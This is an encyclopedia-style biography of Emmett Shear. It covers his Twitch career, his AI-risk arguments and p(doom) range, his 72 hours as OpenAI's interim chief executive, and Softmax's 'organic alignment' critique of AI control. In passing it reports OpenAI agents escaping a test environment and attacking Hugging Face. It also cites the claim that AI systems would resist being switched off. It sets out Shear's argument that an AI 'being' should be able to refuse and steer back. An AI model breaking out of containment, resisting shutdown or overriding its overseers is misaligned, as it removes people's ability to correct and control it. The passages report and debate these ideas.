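# Emmett Shear: Twitch, three days as OpenAI's interim chief executive, and the alignment company Softmax

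## Shear's career at Twitch and his warnings about AI, to November 2023

Emmett Shear (born 1983) is an American entrepreneur who co-founded the live-video site Justin.tv and ran Twitch, the video-game streaming service that grew out of it, until March 2023. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, made him interim chief executive, a post he held for about 72 hours. He now runs Softmax, a San Francisco research company that works on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue goals compatible with those of the people they affect.

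### Kiko, Justin.tv and Twitch

Shear grew up in Seattle, where he met Justin Kan, his future business partner, at age eight. Both went to Yale, and in 2005 they joined the first group of founders at Y Combinator, a firm that funds and coaches very young companies. Sam Altman, later OpenAI's chief executive, was in the same group. Shear and Kan built an online calendar called Kiko, which ended up competing with Google Calendar, and sold the business for about $250,000.

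Their next company, Justin.tv, began as a stunt in which Shear, Kan and two others strapped a camera to Kan's head and streamed his life around the clock (Henshall, 2023, *Who Is Emmett Shear, OpenAI's New CEO?*). The site went live in March 2007. Kan stopped broadcasting his life after eight months, but by then anyone could broadcast on the site, and three years later it had about 31 million visitors a month.

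Video games grew faster than anything else on Justin.tv, so in June 2011 the company moved them to a separate site, TwitchTV. Shear became chief executive that August. Twitch outgrew Justin.tv, which the company closed in August 2014. Later that month, Amazon bought Twitch for $970 million.

Shear stayed on under Amazon for more than eight years. Axios' *Who is Emmett Shear, OpenAI's new interim CEO after Altman's ouster* lists the disputes that had built up by the time he resigned: content moderation, a cut in streamers' share of revenue to 50 percent that led many of the biggest streamers to move to rival sites, and pornographic deepfakes made with AI. He had also advised start-ups since 2011 as a part-time partner at Y Combinator, where Altman was president from 2014 to 2019.

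He had also spent years reading Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and AI researcher who expects superhuman AI to wipe out humanity. According to 404 Media's *New OpenAI CEO Was a Character in a Harry Potter Fanfic*, Shear read Yudkowsky's 660,000-word novel *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* as the instalments came out, and again in 2022. Near the end, a Quidditch player called Emmett Shear falls off a broomstick, a cameo Shear has described as a birthday gift. The novel teaches a style of reasoning and has little to do with AI alignment, but it drew many readers into circles that debate AI and extinction.

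### The argument of June 2023

Shear's warnings concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people. OpenAI's charter, which Henshall quotes, defines AGI in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Definitions of alignment also vary. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes it as making AI systems "behave as intended and responsive to human oversight". This is narrower than the definition given above, under which a system that shares people's goals could count as aligned whether or not it follows their orders.

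Three months after leaving Twitch, on 16 June 2023, Shear explained his fears in a long podcast interview, The Logan Bartlett Show's *Emmett Shear (Co-Founder, Twitch)* (2023). Most of its two hours and 23 minutes went on Twitch and start-ups. The part on AI fears lasts just under 19 minutes, and a stretch on techno-optimism follows it. NDTV and BGR's *OpenAI's new CEO Emmett Shear* (2023) quote the main steps:

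1. New technology is normally worth having. Any technology can be misused, but the "upsides usually outweigh downsides".
2. For now, AI needs people to improve it. As it gets better at solving problems, the problems it can solve will come to include "all of the things you would need to design artificial intelligence".
3. An AI that can design AI can improve itself, and people may then have no hope of reining it in.
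4. "Intelligence is power." Humans dominate the planet "pretty much entirely because we're smarter" than the other animals.

Shear concluded that an intelligence of this kind is "an intrinsically very dangerous thing". Elsewhere he compared AI to "a universe-destroying bomb", according to The Mary Sue, which cited Business Insider. He later shared part of the podcast on X and wrote that it "more or less captures my high level beliefs" about AI and its dangers.

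The first step makes AGI an exception that needs a special reason, and steps 2 and 3 supply that reason. How strong it is depends on whether each generation of AI speeds up the design of the next. Suppose the first redesign takes a year and every later one takes half as long as the one before. The times are then 1 year, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which add up to less than two years however many generations follow. If each improvement is also harder to find, so that better designers only just keep up, every redesign takes a year. AI still overtakes people eventually, but people have time to test each version and to stop. Shear's urgency depends on the fast case, though his conclusion does not strictly need it.

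Step 4 is an analogy, and an obvious objection is that a lone human is no match for a bear. Much of humans' advantage over bears comes from language, strength in numbers and tools built up over thousands of years. A defender of Shear can answer that intelligence made all of these possible, and that AI systems can be copied, communicate and draw on everything people have written down.

A larger gap in the argument is that power need not lead to harm. Humans have driven other species to extinction mostly while pursuing something else, such as farmland, so the analogy implies a danger to people only if a powerful AI would want things that conflict with what people need. Yudkowsky's school fills this gap with two further claims. The orthogonality thesis holds that a system of any intelligence can have almost any goal. Instrumental convergence is the claim that most goals give a system reason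 to gather resources and resist being switched off. Both claims also come up in a debate about extinction risk between Liron Shapira and the programmer Casey Muratori. Shear seems to have adopted this part of Yudkowsky's case almost entirely. "I buy his doom argument," he said in the podcast that 404 Media quotes. "I buy the chain and the logic."

### Between 5 and 50 percent

Shear was less certain than Yudkowsky. People who worry about AI often sum up their view in a p(doom), their estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Shear put his at 5 to 50 percent, a range he called a "bid-ask spread" and said was wide "because I have a lot of uncertainty".

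The phrase comes from trading. A dealer quotes a bid, the price at which the dealer will buy, and a higher ask, the price at which the dealer will sell. The gap tends to be wider when the dealer knows less about what the thing is worth. Taken literally, the phrase means that if a ticket paid $1 in the event of an AI catastrophe, and collecting were no problem, Shear would buy it at 5 cents or less and sell it at 50 cents or more. He would decline to trade in between, so he isn't committed to any particular number in that range.

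Anyone who wants a single figure has to choose a way of averaging, and the choice changes the answer a good deal.

| Method | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | (5 + 50) / 2 | 27.5% |
| Geometric mean of the probabilities | √(0.05 × 0.50) | about 16% |
| Geometric mean of the odds | odds of 1/19 and 1; √(1/19) ≈ 0.229; 0.229 / 1.229 | about 19% |

The ordinary average treats every percentage point alike, so the top of the range dominates it. The geometric mean works by ratios and gives 16 percent, which is roughly three times 5 and a third of 50. That seems reasonable for a quantity known only to within a factor of ten, but the method gives inconsistent results. Applied to the chance of *avoiding* catastrophe, which runs from 50 to 95 percent, it gives 69 percent, leaving 31 percent for catastrophe, nearly double the first answer. Averaging the odds (the chance that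 something happens divided by the chance that it does not) removes the inconsistency. Shear never chose a method, and a bid and an ask do not require one. A play-money prediction market on his next *P(Doom)* figure converts a range of up to 15 points into its midpoint and ignores anything wider, so a repeat of "5 to 50" would not settle it.

According to the same market, p(doom) has no standard definition, which makes comparisons between people difficult. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety research at OpenAI, put the chance of an AI takeover in which many or most humans die at 10 to 20 percent, as reported in *OpenAI's former top safety researcher says there's a '10 to 20% chance'* (Bove, 2023). BGR gives 22 percent as his figure for any AI takeover. When Bartlett raised Christiano's estimates with him, Shear replied, "That should cause you to s–t your pants." Newcomer's *AI Kills Us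 All* reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gave a 10 to 25 percent chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", which need not mean extinction. Shear's range covers all of these numbers. In 2023 it put him among the worried insiders of the AI industry, though well below Yudkowsky's estimate.

### The case for a slowdown

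Shear's warnings were stronger than his proposed remedy, which was to slow AI development. In a September 2023 post, reproduced in Vice's *'I'm a Doomer'*, he described slowing down as "sort of like pausing except it's slowing down". If the current speed was 10, he wrote, a pause meant 0, and "I think we should aim for a 1-2 instead." That month, in My First Million's *Emmett Shear* (2023), he also spent a quarter of an hour discussing whether AI would kill everyone.

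A speed of 1 to 2 would be a cut of 80 to 90 percent, so a year's progress at the 2023 pace would take five to ten years. Shear did not say what the speed measures. It could be computing power, the ability of the best models or the rate of new releases. The closest he came to an answer was a chart he posted on 18 November, the day before his appointment at OpenAI. In it, he described "doomers" as wanting to "slow down capabilities research", meaning the work that makes AI more able, and "safetyists" as wanting regulation that requires safety and guards against bias. He had applied both labels to himself. If the speed refers to capabilities research, the slowdown would let alignment research continue at full speed and give it time to catch up.

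Shear stressed that he had nothing against technology. In August he described himself as "basically e/acc on literally everything except" the attempt to build human-level AGI, which he called "a pit trap with spikes" on the road to progress. E/acc, or effective accelerationism, is a Silicon Valley movement that wants technology, including AI, to advance as fast as possible. Shear had no patience with the movement itself, and in April had said that it "rejects reality". In June he praised Meta as "in many ways, the only company taking AI safety truly seriously", because it was not building models at the frontier. The compliment was backhanded, but it shows that he judged companies more by how far they pushed capabilities than by what they published about safety.

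### Objections and replies

There are no past AGIs from which to calculate the rate of disaster, so a p(doom) is a subjective estimate. Shear partly conceded this by giving a range of 5 to 50 percent. The usual reply is that governments and companies have to decide anyway, and that the bottom of the range is enough to decide on. With about 8 billion people alive, a 5 percent chance of extinction amounts to 400 million expected deaths, before counting future generations. Critics sometimes call such reasoning Pascal's wager, after the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite reward should govern how one lives. In the Shapira debate, this criticism comes up over a risk of 0.1 percent, where it has some force, but 5 percent is an ordinary risk, of a size that people insure against. The reply still works only if 5 percent is a defensible minimum, and the only support for that is the chain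 of steps above. A reader who doubts the steps about self-improvement or conflicting goals can put the number far lower, and Shear had no data to show that they were wrong.

Another complaint concerns motive. In Axios' *AI's doom or boom* (2024), the editor Scott Rosenberg observes that prophets of doom and prophets of abundance agree on AI's gigantic power, a self-serving view that puts their own work at the centre of the universe. He adds that technologies tend to end up big but smaller than advertised. The charge of self-interest fits someone raising money for an AI laboratory better than it fitted Shear in June 2023, when he had just left a streaming company. Even where it fits, the charge doesn't show which step of the argument is wrong.

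The investor Marc Andreessen opposed slowing AI. His 2023 manifesto, as Vice summarises it, treats doing so through regulation as akin to a form of murder, because AI would save lives that a delay would forfeit. Shear's exemption for everything except AGI partly answers this objection, since he did not want to slow tools such as a medical model that reads scans. The two men disagree about whether AGI can be separated from other AI in this way. If the same general-purpose models produce both the cures and the danger, slowing one slows the other, and the question becomes how many years of lost benefit a given reduction in risk is worth. People would die during a delay, but the lost progress could be made up later, which would be impossible after extinction.

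A developer who slows down alone may let a less careful one take the lead. Shear's target does little to prevent this, since a laboratory moving at 2 while its rivals move at 10 falls behind almost as fast as one that has stopped. A slowdown, like a pause, therefore needs an agreement or a law that binds the main developers, and his 2023 posts do not say how to get one. Anthropic had promised to pause training if its models' abilities outran its control of them, but it withdrew the commitment in February 2026, arguing against one developer pausing alone, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

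OpenAI did slow down for a time that August, after its agents broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI repository Hugging Face, and after early signs that its forthcoming model Astra might be dangerously good at hacking. *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes the attack. OpenAI said on 18 August that it had paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and that its largest planned run remained on hold while it gathered more evidence of alignment. This was one company's temporary response to particular hazards, whereas Shear had asked for a lasting slowdown.

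## His three days as OpenAI's interim chief executive

On Sunday 19 November 2023, two days after dismissing Sam Altman, OpenAI's board asked Shear to run the company. He had chosen not to work full-time for the previous eight months and was looking after his baby son. He accepted within hours. By Tuesday night the board had agreed to bring Altman back.

### How four directors could dismiss Altman

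OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it restructured to raise money from investors, but the nonprofit's board kept control of the whole organisation. When it announced Altman's removal, OpenAI (2023) restated that the directors' duty was to the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, and that the independent directors held no shares. Robison (2023), in *OpenAI names Twitch cofounder Emmett Shear new interim CEO*, puts Microsoft's investment at $13 billion, but Microsoft had no seat on the board.

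The board had six members. Three worked at OpenAI. They were Altman, Greg Brockman, who was the company's president and the board's chairman, and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The outsiders were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner, an AI policy specialist at Georgetown University. Three other directors had left earlier that year, according to Platformer's *The OpenAI saga isn’t over just yet*, and the remaining six could not agree on replacements. Toner later testified that Altman had contributed to a deadlock over adding an AI safety specialist. Heath's *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* lists Paul Christiano among the candidates. Shear had discussed Christiano's estimates of the risk that June.

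The board had six members, so four votes were enough to remove Altman. On 16 November Sutskever and the three outsiders signed a document that ended Altman's employment and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. The document became an exhibit in OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. Field's *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* describes the document and many of the text messages from that weekend.

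### Friday to Sunday

Sutskever told Altman on a video call at noon on Friday 17 November that the board was firing him and that the news would be out very soon, according to Brockman's account, which Lawler relayed in The Verge's live coverage. The directors wrote publicly that Altman "was not consistently candid" with them, but gave no example. They removed Brockman as chairman but expected him to stay on as president. He resigned within hours, and several senior researchers followed. Microsoft had no warning, and its shares fell 1.7 percent that day, cutting its market value by nearly $47 billion.

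By Saturday the board was discussing Altman's return, according to unnamed sources cited by The Verge (2023). Altman came to the office on Sunday and posted a photograph of himself holding a guest badge. The talks stalled over who would sit on the board and what its role would be, Chang, Ludlow and colleagues (2023) reported. Altman reportedly wanted the directors to resign and to clear him of wrongdoing. The directors let a 5 pm deadline pass and looked for another chief executive.

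The board needed a new interim chief executive because Murati seemed to the directors to have changed sides. Bloomberg reported on Sunday, citing unnamed sources, that she was trying to rehire Altman and Brockman, and the court exhibits support this. In one exchange Altman asked whether D'Angelo knew that she had rehired him, and she said yes. She also told Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, that she would not sign what seems to have been the board's statement defending the dismissal. The directors had reason to expect her support, since complaints from Murati and Sutskever had helped persuade them to act. Toner said Murati was waiting to see which side would prevail. She testified that Murati would stay on as interim chief only if the board could "legitimize" its decision, and did not realize that her own support would have done that.

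On Sunday evening Murati texted Altman that the directors "want to have a new ceo in place tonight" and that it would not be her. When he asked who it was, she replied, "New guy is rando twitch guy." Field puts the start of this exchange at around 2:30 on Monday morning, which cannot be San Francisco time, because The Verge had reported Shear's appointment by 9:21 pm on Sunday. If the exhibit uses Universal Time, the exchange began at around 6:30 pm on Sunday in San Francisco, which is consistent with The Verge's report.

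The board had other ideas before it appointed Shear. Nat Friedman, a former head of the code-hosting site GitHub, and Alex Wang, a co-founder of the data company Scale AI, reportedly turned the job down, according to Gizmodo's *Former OpenAI CEO*. There is stronger evidence, from Sutskever's deposition, of talk after the firing about a merger with Anthropic, which could have put Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in charge of OpenAI. Rocket Drew reported in The Information that Anthropic at first expressed "excitement" about the idea.

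The directors' reason for choosing Shear is still unknown. Gizmodo's writer thought they "undoubtedly" chose him for his fear of AI. This is plausible, since he had called for a slowdown two months earlier, and Murati told Altman that the directors did not want Altman's "hand on agi". But neither Friedman nor Wang was known for wanting to slow AI down. If the reports about them are right, the board probably wanted, above all, someone who had run a technology company, was free, and would start that night.

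### Shear's statement

At about 1 a.m. on Monday, Shear (2023) explained himself in a long post on X, which Axios' *OpenAI board names a new interim CEO* reprints in full. He had spent Sunday talking to the board and a few major partners and listening to employees. He praised what Altman and the staff had built, and wrote that the partnership with Microsoft "remains strong". He also bluntly criticized the board that had just hired him, writing that the "process and communications around Sam's removal has been handled very badly" and that this had "seriously damaged our trust".

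He then set out a plan for his first 30 days:

1. Hire an independent investigator to look into the entire process that had led to this point and write a full report.
2. Keep talking to as many employees, partners, investors and customers as possible, and share the main lessons.
3. Reform the management team, in light of the recent departures, into one that could "drive results for our customers".

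The first item is worded broadly enough to cover the directors' conduct as well as Altman's, so Shear was proposing to investigate his own employers. He added that he would make changes depending on what he learned, up to "pushing strongly for significant governance changes if necessary". He could only push, because under OpenAI's structure the board decided who governed the company and could dismiss him as easily as it had dismissed Altman. The third item was closest to a chief executive's ordinary powers, but it assumed that the people who had left were not coming back. He also warned that real progress on many of the main concerns might take longer than a month.

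In a postscript, Shear wrote that he had checked the board's reasoning before taking the job. He said the board "did *not* remove Sam over any specific disagreement on safety" and that its reasoning was "completely different". He added that he wouldn't have accepted without the board's support for "commercializing our awesome models".

Although Shear had called for a slowdown, that last remark need not be a reversal, because OpenAI could slow its research and keep selling its existing models. In practice the two are hard to separate, since sales pay for research and customers expect better models. On his first night, Shear also had a more pressing need to reassure staff and Microsoft, who were deciding whether to stay.

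### The staff revolt and the talks

Employees were not reassured, and when the board announced Shear's appointment on Slack, they answered with an obscene emoji. Microsoft said on Monday that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research unit there, and Nadella offered jobs to everyone at OpenAI. But the move was never quite settled. The Verge's live coverage noted that in interviews that evening Nadella did not seem to know whether Altman would join.

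Employees then signed an open letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft. Among their complaints was that the board had replaced Murati "against the best interests of the company". Murati was the first to sign. The count rose fast:

- **Monday 20 November:** CryptoSlate's *Interim OpenAI CEO Emmett Shear announces investigation as staff revolts against board* gives 505 signatures at some point that day and calls this over 70 percent of staff. Out of the 770 employees in later reports, it is 66 percent.
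- **By Tuesday 21 November, less than 48 hours into Shear's term:** BusinessDay gives 750 of 770, or 97 percent. Field's figure of more than 750 "within days" supports this, as does The Star's *OpenAI’s Altman ouster was result of drawn-out tensions* (2023), which describes nearly the whole workforce of about 770 as having signed.

Sutskever was one of them. Early on Monday, Murati texted Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, that they were "close to having the board resign" and that Sutskever had signed. Sutskever had told Altman that he was fired and had told staff about Shear, but he was now asking for Altman back. He later testified that he changed his mind because he thought OpenAI would otherwise "be destroyed".

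Bloomberg, citing unnamed people, reported that Shear still had not received a clear explanation of Altman's firing and did not plan to stay unless the board gave him one in writing. Horetski's *Emmett Shear threatening to leave OpenAI* describes this as a demand for evidence of Altman's wrongdoing. BusinessDay and Gizmodo also reported the threat, but all three accounts rely on Bloomberg and do not independently confirm it.

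Gizmodo concluded that Shear must have taken the job knowing nothing about why Altman had gone, but Shear wrote in his postscript that he had checked. Both accounts may be partly true. A director could have told him by phone that the problem was honesty, not safety, and that could have been enough for him to accept the job, even if he saw no evidence that he could show to 770 angry employees. The directors did have such evidence, including a 52-page memo from Sutskever with screenshots that Murati had supplied, but it is unclear whether they ever showed it to Shear.

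His part in the talks is better documented than the threat, though still only second-hand. On Monday night Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice-president for global affairs, sent staff a memo confirming that Altman, the remaining directors and Shear were negotiating and would continue on Tuesday morning. The Verge's *OpenAI exec to employees* (2023) relays the memo from Bloomberg. It does not indicate what Shear argued for.

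Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined the board. Of the four directors who had fired Altman, only D'Angelo kept his seat. According to Platformer's unnamed sources, Altman's side had first demanded that every director resign. By holding out, the directors kept D'Angelo on the board, won a say in who joined it, and secured an independent investigation. The Star reported that they also refused Altman's request for a statement clearing him.

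Shear posted that night that he was "deeply pleased by this result, after ~72 very intense hours of work". He wrote that he had not been sure of the right path when he arrived, and that this one had "maximized safety alongside doing right by all stakeholders" (Taylor, 2023, *Emmett Shear lasted just 72 hours as Sam Altman’s replacement*). Altman replied to one of Shear's posts the next day, "lol love you Emmett."

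Shear held the job for less than 72 hours, even counting from the board's phone call, which he said came on Sunday. Gizmodo put his tenure at 55 hours and 32 minutes, and about 51 hours passed between the first reports of his appointment and midnight on Tuesday.

### Reviews and testimony since

Under the new board, the law firm WilmerHale carried out the investigation that Shear had promised. Bret Taylor, by then OpenAI's chairman, summarised the result in May 2024. In the wording quoted by Windows Central, the firm had concluded that the old board's decision "was not based on concerns regarding product safety or security", or on the pace of development, OpenAI's finances or its statements to investors, customers or partners. *Ex-OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was briefly ousted as CEO* (2024) goes further, saying that the firm cleared Altman of wrongdoing, but the quoted passage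 only rules out several motives and leaves open whether Altman had been honest with the board.

Shivon Zilis, a former director whom Musk's lawyers called as a witness in 2026, testified that the firm had not told the public what really happened, according to Robertson, Lopatto and Field. Zilis was not neutral, but the chairman's summary did fall well short of the "full report" Shear had promised.

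Toner backed Shear's postscript within weeks. In December 2023 she told the Wall Street Journal that the firing had been about a lack of trust and not about AI safety, as Fortune (2023) reported. McCauley's deposition complicates this a little. She agreed that six matters had counted against Altman:

- He dragged his feet over adding a safety expert to the board.
- He told the directors that a safety board had approved three enhancements to the model GPT-4. One later account, summarised in *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, has Toner discovering that it had approved only one.
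- He did not tell them about a GPT-4 test in India that had skipped the safety board's review.
- He did not tell them before OpenAI released ChatGPT.
- He claimed, falsely by McCauley's account, that she had said Toner should obviously leave the board.
- He misreported the legal department as saying that the newer GPT-4 Turbo needed no safety review.

Four of the six concern safety oversight. But most of these are complaints that Altman misled the directors or withheld information from them, and none is a dispute about whether a particular model was too dangerous to release. Shear's phrase, "any specific disagreement on safety", was therefore accurate and rather carefully chosen, but it could mislead readers into thinking that safety had nothing to do with the firing.

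His criticism of the process has held up well too, and people on opposite sides now share it. Murati testified that the board "had not followed a process that could be trusted". Sutskever, in a deposition on 1 October 2025, called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. Altman told the jury that the directors gave him little justification beyond the claim that he had not been forthcoming, as Quartz (2026) reported. Each had reasons to say so, since Altman was defending his reputation, and Murati and Sutskever had both helped to start the effort to remove him, which they later opposed. The jury sided with OpenAI in May 2026 and the judge dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. The case was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding mission, so the verdict does not settle whether the board was right to fire Altman.

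### Peacemaker or placeholder

Shear describes himself as "part of the solution" to a crisis he had not caused. He plainly did not cause it, since he had no role at OpenAI until the Sunday. There is some evidence that he helped resolve it. He was in the talks, he had asked for an independent investigation before they resumed, and the final deal included one. If he did threaten to resign, the directors faced losing a third chief executive in a week, which must have made it harder for them to hold out. None of this shows that he changed the outcome. The directors had their own reason to want an investigation, because they believed it would vindicate them. Murati also thought the board was close to resigning within hours of his appointment, before he could have done much.

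There is a stronger case that no interim chief could have had real power. Almost the whole staff was ready to leave, and the threat was credible because Microsoft had begun to work out the cost of hiring them. In texts that Heath describes, OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, told Altman and Nadella that paying employees for their OpenAI shares would cost $25 billion, or $29 billion with Sutskever's included. Microsoft also ran the data centres where OpenAI trained its models, and had reportedly paid only a fraction of the cash it had promised. Murati testified that the company was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". Shear could not train a model or keep a research team together without people who had already taken Altman's side.

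A chief executive who can't run the company may still influence a settlement, and Shear was unusually free to do so. He had no stake in the original quarrel, had not asked for the job, and seems to have been willing to give it up. Altman's allies could not have counted on that from every candidate the board might have hired. An interim chief who wanted to stay could have helped the directors hold out until the staff had gone to Microsoft. On this view, Shear's main contribution was to avoid prolonging the fight. This modest claim fits the evidence better than his own account or Gizmodo's jibe about what "this guy" had done to call himself part of the solution.

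The episode is a poor test of his ideas about AI. He had no time to slow anything down, and his only public commitment on the subject was to keep selling the models. The claim in his last post that the outcome "maximized safety" is also hard to assess. If the whole staff would otherwise have rebuilt OpenAI inside Microsoft, keeping them under a nonprofit board with a mission was arguably safer. But they returned to Altman under a board that had just lost three of the four directors who had tried to hold him to account.

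## Organic alignment: the idea and the objections to it

In 2023 Shear wanted companies to slow AI down. At Softmax he has mostly argued that they are building the wrong kind of AI. He and his co-founders, Adam Goldstein and David Bloomin, want AI systems that treat people well because they share a goal with those people, whether or not they take orders. The company calls this organic alignment.

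*Align to flourish*, Softmax's mission statement, says that all alignment between individuals is ultimately a matter of sharing fundamental goals. Organic alignment, which it defines without reference to obedience, occurs when individuals who depend on one another take on a common goal, "the healthy development and flourishing of the group as a whole".

### Cells with a common goal

Softmax's main example is the body. A liver cell processes chemicals and a muscle cell contracts, so their day-to-day goals are quite different. But both keep the organism alive, which Softmax counts as a deeper, shared goal. Specialisation makes each kind of cell depend on the others, and the result is a new individual rather than just a large colony. Its goals are not a simple sum of its cells' goals. Softmax sees the same process in animal packs, families, companies and nations.

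The process never finishes. The body keeps adjusting how many red blood cells it makes, and a family stays together only because its members keep repairing their ties. In Complex Systems' *AI alignment, with Emmett Shear*, an interview from July 2025, the host Patrick McKenzie raised cancer as an exception. Shear replied that most cells never turn cancerous because they act to remain part of the body, and some destroy themselves when damage makes cancer likely. The immune system only catches the exceptions, he said, and he compared it to the police, who deal with the few people whom ordinary concern for others has not kept from crime.

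This way of talking about cells draws heavily on the work of Michael Levin, a biologist at Tufts University whom Softmax has listed among its collaborators. Levin studies how cells use electrical signals to coordinate what they build. When a flatworm is cut into pieces, each piece can regrow into a whole worm, then stop growing when the shape is right. Levin describes the right shape as a goal held by the group of cells. In his account, connections between cells widen their goals from their own survival to that of an organ or a body, and a cancer cell has lost those connections and gone back to pursuing only its own survival. His laboratory reduced tumour formation in tadpoles by changing the electrical state of cells that still carried a cancer-causing gene. This work appeals to Softmax because it suggests parts that stop cooperating with the whole can sometimes rejoin it.

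Softmax also wants to measure group membership. It sponsored *Causal Emergence 2.0*, a paper by the neuroscientist Erik Hoel on how much each level of a system helps explain what the system does. For example, biology, family and economics might each explain a share of a person's behaviour, with the shares adding up to one. Shear holds that a person is part of a family to the degree that treating them as part of it makes their behaviour easier to predict. He concedes that the method still needs too much computation to be practical.

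The cells of a body are only a starting point for thinking about alignment, because a cell does not know that it belongs to anything and cannot choose to leave. In Shear's view, a dog knows that it belongs to its pack but does not wonder whether to join another. People can choose to join a group, strengthen their ties to it or leave. Shear thinks a safe AI needs at least this human ability, since it will belong to many overlapping groups whose interests conflict.

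### Why control should get worse as AI gets better

Softmax's name for the usual approach is hierarchical alignment. The case against it runs as follows:

1. Most laboratories align an AI by having it obey someone or follow a set of rules. Both are forms of control, and control implies a hierarchy.
2. A hierarchy works until the person or the rules at the top are wrong.
3. Sooner or later they will be wrong, because rules are simplified models of what is good and the world keeps changing.
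4. "The smarter the subordinate, the more likely this is."
5. Hierarchical alignment therefore works best when AI is weak and people need it least, and worst when AI is strong.

Shear's favourite illustration of step 3 is the work-to-rule strike, in which employees halt a company by doing exactly what the rules require.

Step 4 needs more support, because a rule does not become worse when a clever person reads it. However, a more capable AI will act in more situations that nobody foresaw when writing its rules, and its supervisors will find its decisions harder to judge. But intelligence also helps a subordinate work out what an order was for. Séb Krier, who leads AGI policy development at Google DeepMind, debated Shear in a16z's *Emmett Shear on Building AI That Actually Cares* (2025) and observed that language models had eased some of the expected difficulties of getting AI to follow instructions.

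Shear's better argument is that people's wishes are not wise enough to direct unlimited power, even if the AI understands their orders perfectly. A mad king needs other people to carry out his commands, and eventually they stop listening or kill him. A superhuman tool would remove that check. In The Cognitive Revolution's transcript of the debate, *Controlling Tools or Aligning Creatures?*, Shear compares handing out such tools to giving everyone atomic bombs. He told McKenzie that doing what users mean is better than doing what they say, but that both "lead to the exact same endpoint".

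Softmax makes the opposite claim about organic alignment, that the smarter an agent is, the better it can align itself. Shear explains this with the idea of an attractor basin, a set of states from which a system tends to return to the same place, as a marble pushed up the side of a bowl rolls back. An organically aligned agent has a model of itself and of the group. It notices when it is drifting away and changes its behaviour to get back. A smarter agent should do both more accurately.

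Getting smarter helps an agent stay aligned only if it already wants to. A confidence trickster also needs a good model of other people, and becomes more dangerous as that model improves. Shear accepts this condition, since he says that getting smarter helps an agent stay aligned *if* it is in the shared basin. But defenders of control can say much the same of an AI that sincerely wants to follow its instructions, because greater intelligence would help it do so. The comparison therefore depends on which kind of basin is easier to get an AI into.

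### The capacity to align

Softmax works mainly on the earlier problem of whether a system *can* align, which Shear distinguishes from whether it *does*. He also made this distinction in TBPN's *Twitch co-founder Emmett Shear's new AI safety startup Softmax* (2025).

Shear starts from the claim that people can't give an AI a goal, only a description from which it has to infer the goal. In a textbook example that Krier recalled, a robot told to clean a room puts the baby in the bin. Shear calls this incompetence at inferring what the speaker wanted. He uses "technical alignment" for the whole ability a capable agent needs: to infer the goal, weigh it against the goals it already has, and choose actions that achieve it. Krier uses the term more narrowly, to mean that an AI does what he instructs rather than some variant of it.

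Neither meaning settles which goals are good. Shear thinks goals grow out of something more basic that he calls care, meaning how much weight an agent gives to different states of the world. He pays close attention to the states his son might be in and very little to those of a rock. He guesses that an agent learns this weighting from what has correlated with survival or, in a trained network, with reward. If so, care depends heavily on what the training rewards. An agent rewarded for winning with its teammates might come to care about them or only about winning, and it would behave the same either way as long as helping them also helped it win.

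### Tools, beings and the AI that says no

Shear's objection to control is also moral. He argues that anything that must accept steering and can never steer back is a slave, unless it is a tool. He believes an AGI would be a being, because general intelligence requires judgement and thinking for oneself. He sees the difference between a tool and a being as one of degree, and is happy for companies to keep building steerable tools that are less intelligent than people.

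Shear judges whether something is a being by its behaviour, including what researchers can observe inside it. He would look for states that a system keeps returning to, as a thermostat returns a room to a set temperature. The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle treats such states as the system's beliefs. To feel pain, the system would also need a model of its own states, so that it could be *too* hot, and a further model of whether things were getting better or worse. Shear also looks for higher layers, in which longer patterns resemble feelings and movement between those patterns resembles thought. If he found all six of the layers he describes, he would seriously consider the system a thinking being. In November 2025 he was sure that language models lacked them. He assumes that a system with the right dynamics would really feel something, but many philosophers reject this.

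Krier also rejects it, or at least doubts it. He thinks even a superintelligent AI could remain a tool, an extension of human agency, and that a model which outputs "I'm hungry" is not in the position of a hungry person. Shear repeatedly asked him what observation would change his mind. Krier said he was open to changing it but had no clear answer. Shear called that inadequate, given the moral disaster if Krier was wrong. Krier replied that mistakes in the other direction also do harm. In an interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, the philosopher Will MacAskill describes a scale from a hammer, which never pushes back, to an AI with wholly its own goals. He thinks the interesting debate is about where between the two AI should be.

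Shear's practical reason for wanting a being is that it can refuse. He compares a good AI to American soldiers, who obey the chain of command because they think it serves the country. He believes they would mostly choose the country if the two conflicted. But a company can also train a tool to refuse requests for nerve gas, so Shear's point must be that a list of forbidden requests will miss some harmful ones, and that an agent that cares about the victims will recognise those requests.

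He does not think chatbots have reached this stage. He describes them as mirrors with a bias, or "fun house mirrors" in TBPN's headline. He says they reflect the user because they lack a stable self, and the user may fall in love with the reflection, as Narcissus did. He suggests putting the chatbot in a group conversation, where it cannot mirror five people at once and would learn more about how groups work. He said the models of 2025 were bad at group conversation because they had little practice in judging when to speak.

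### Risk and pace since 2024

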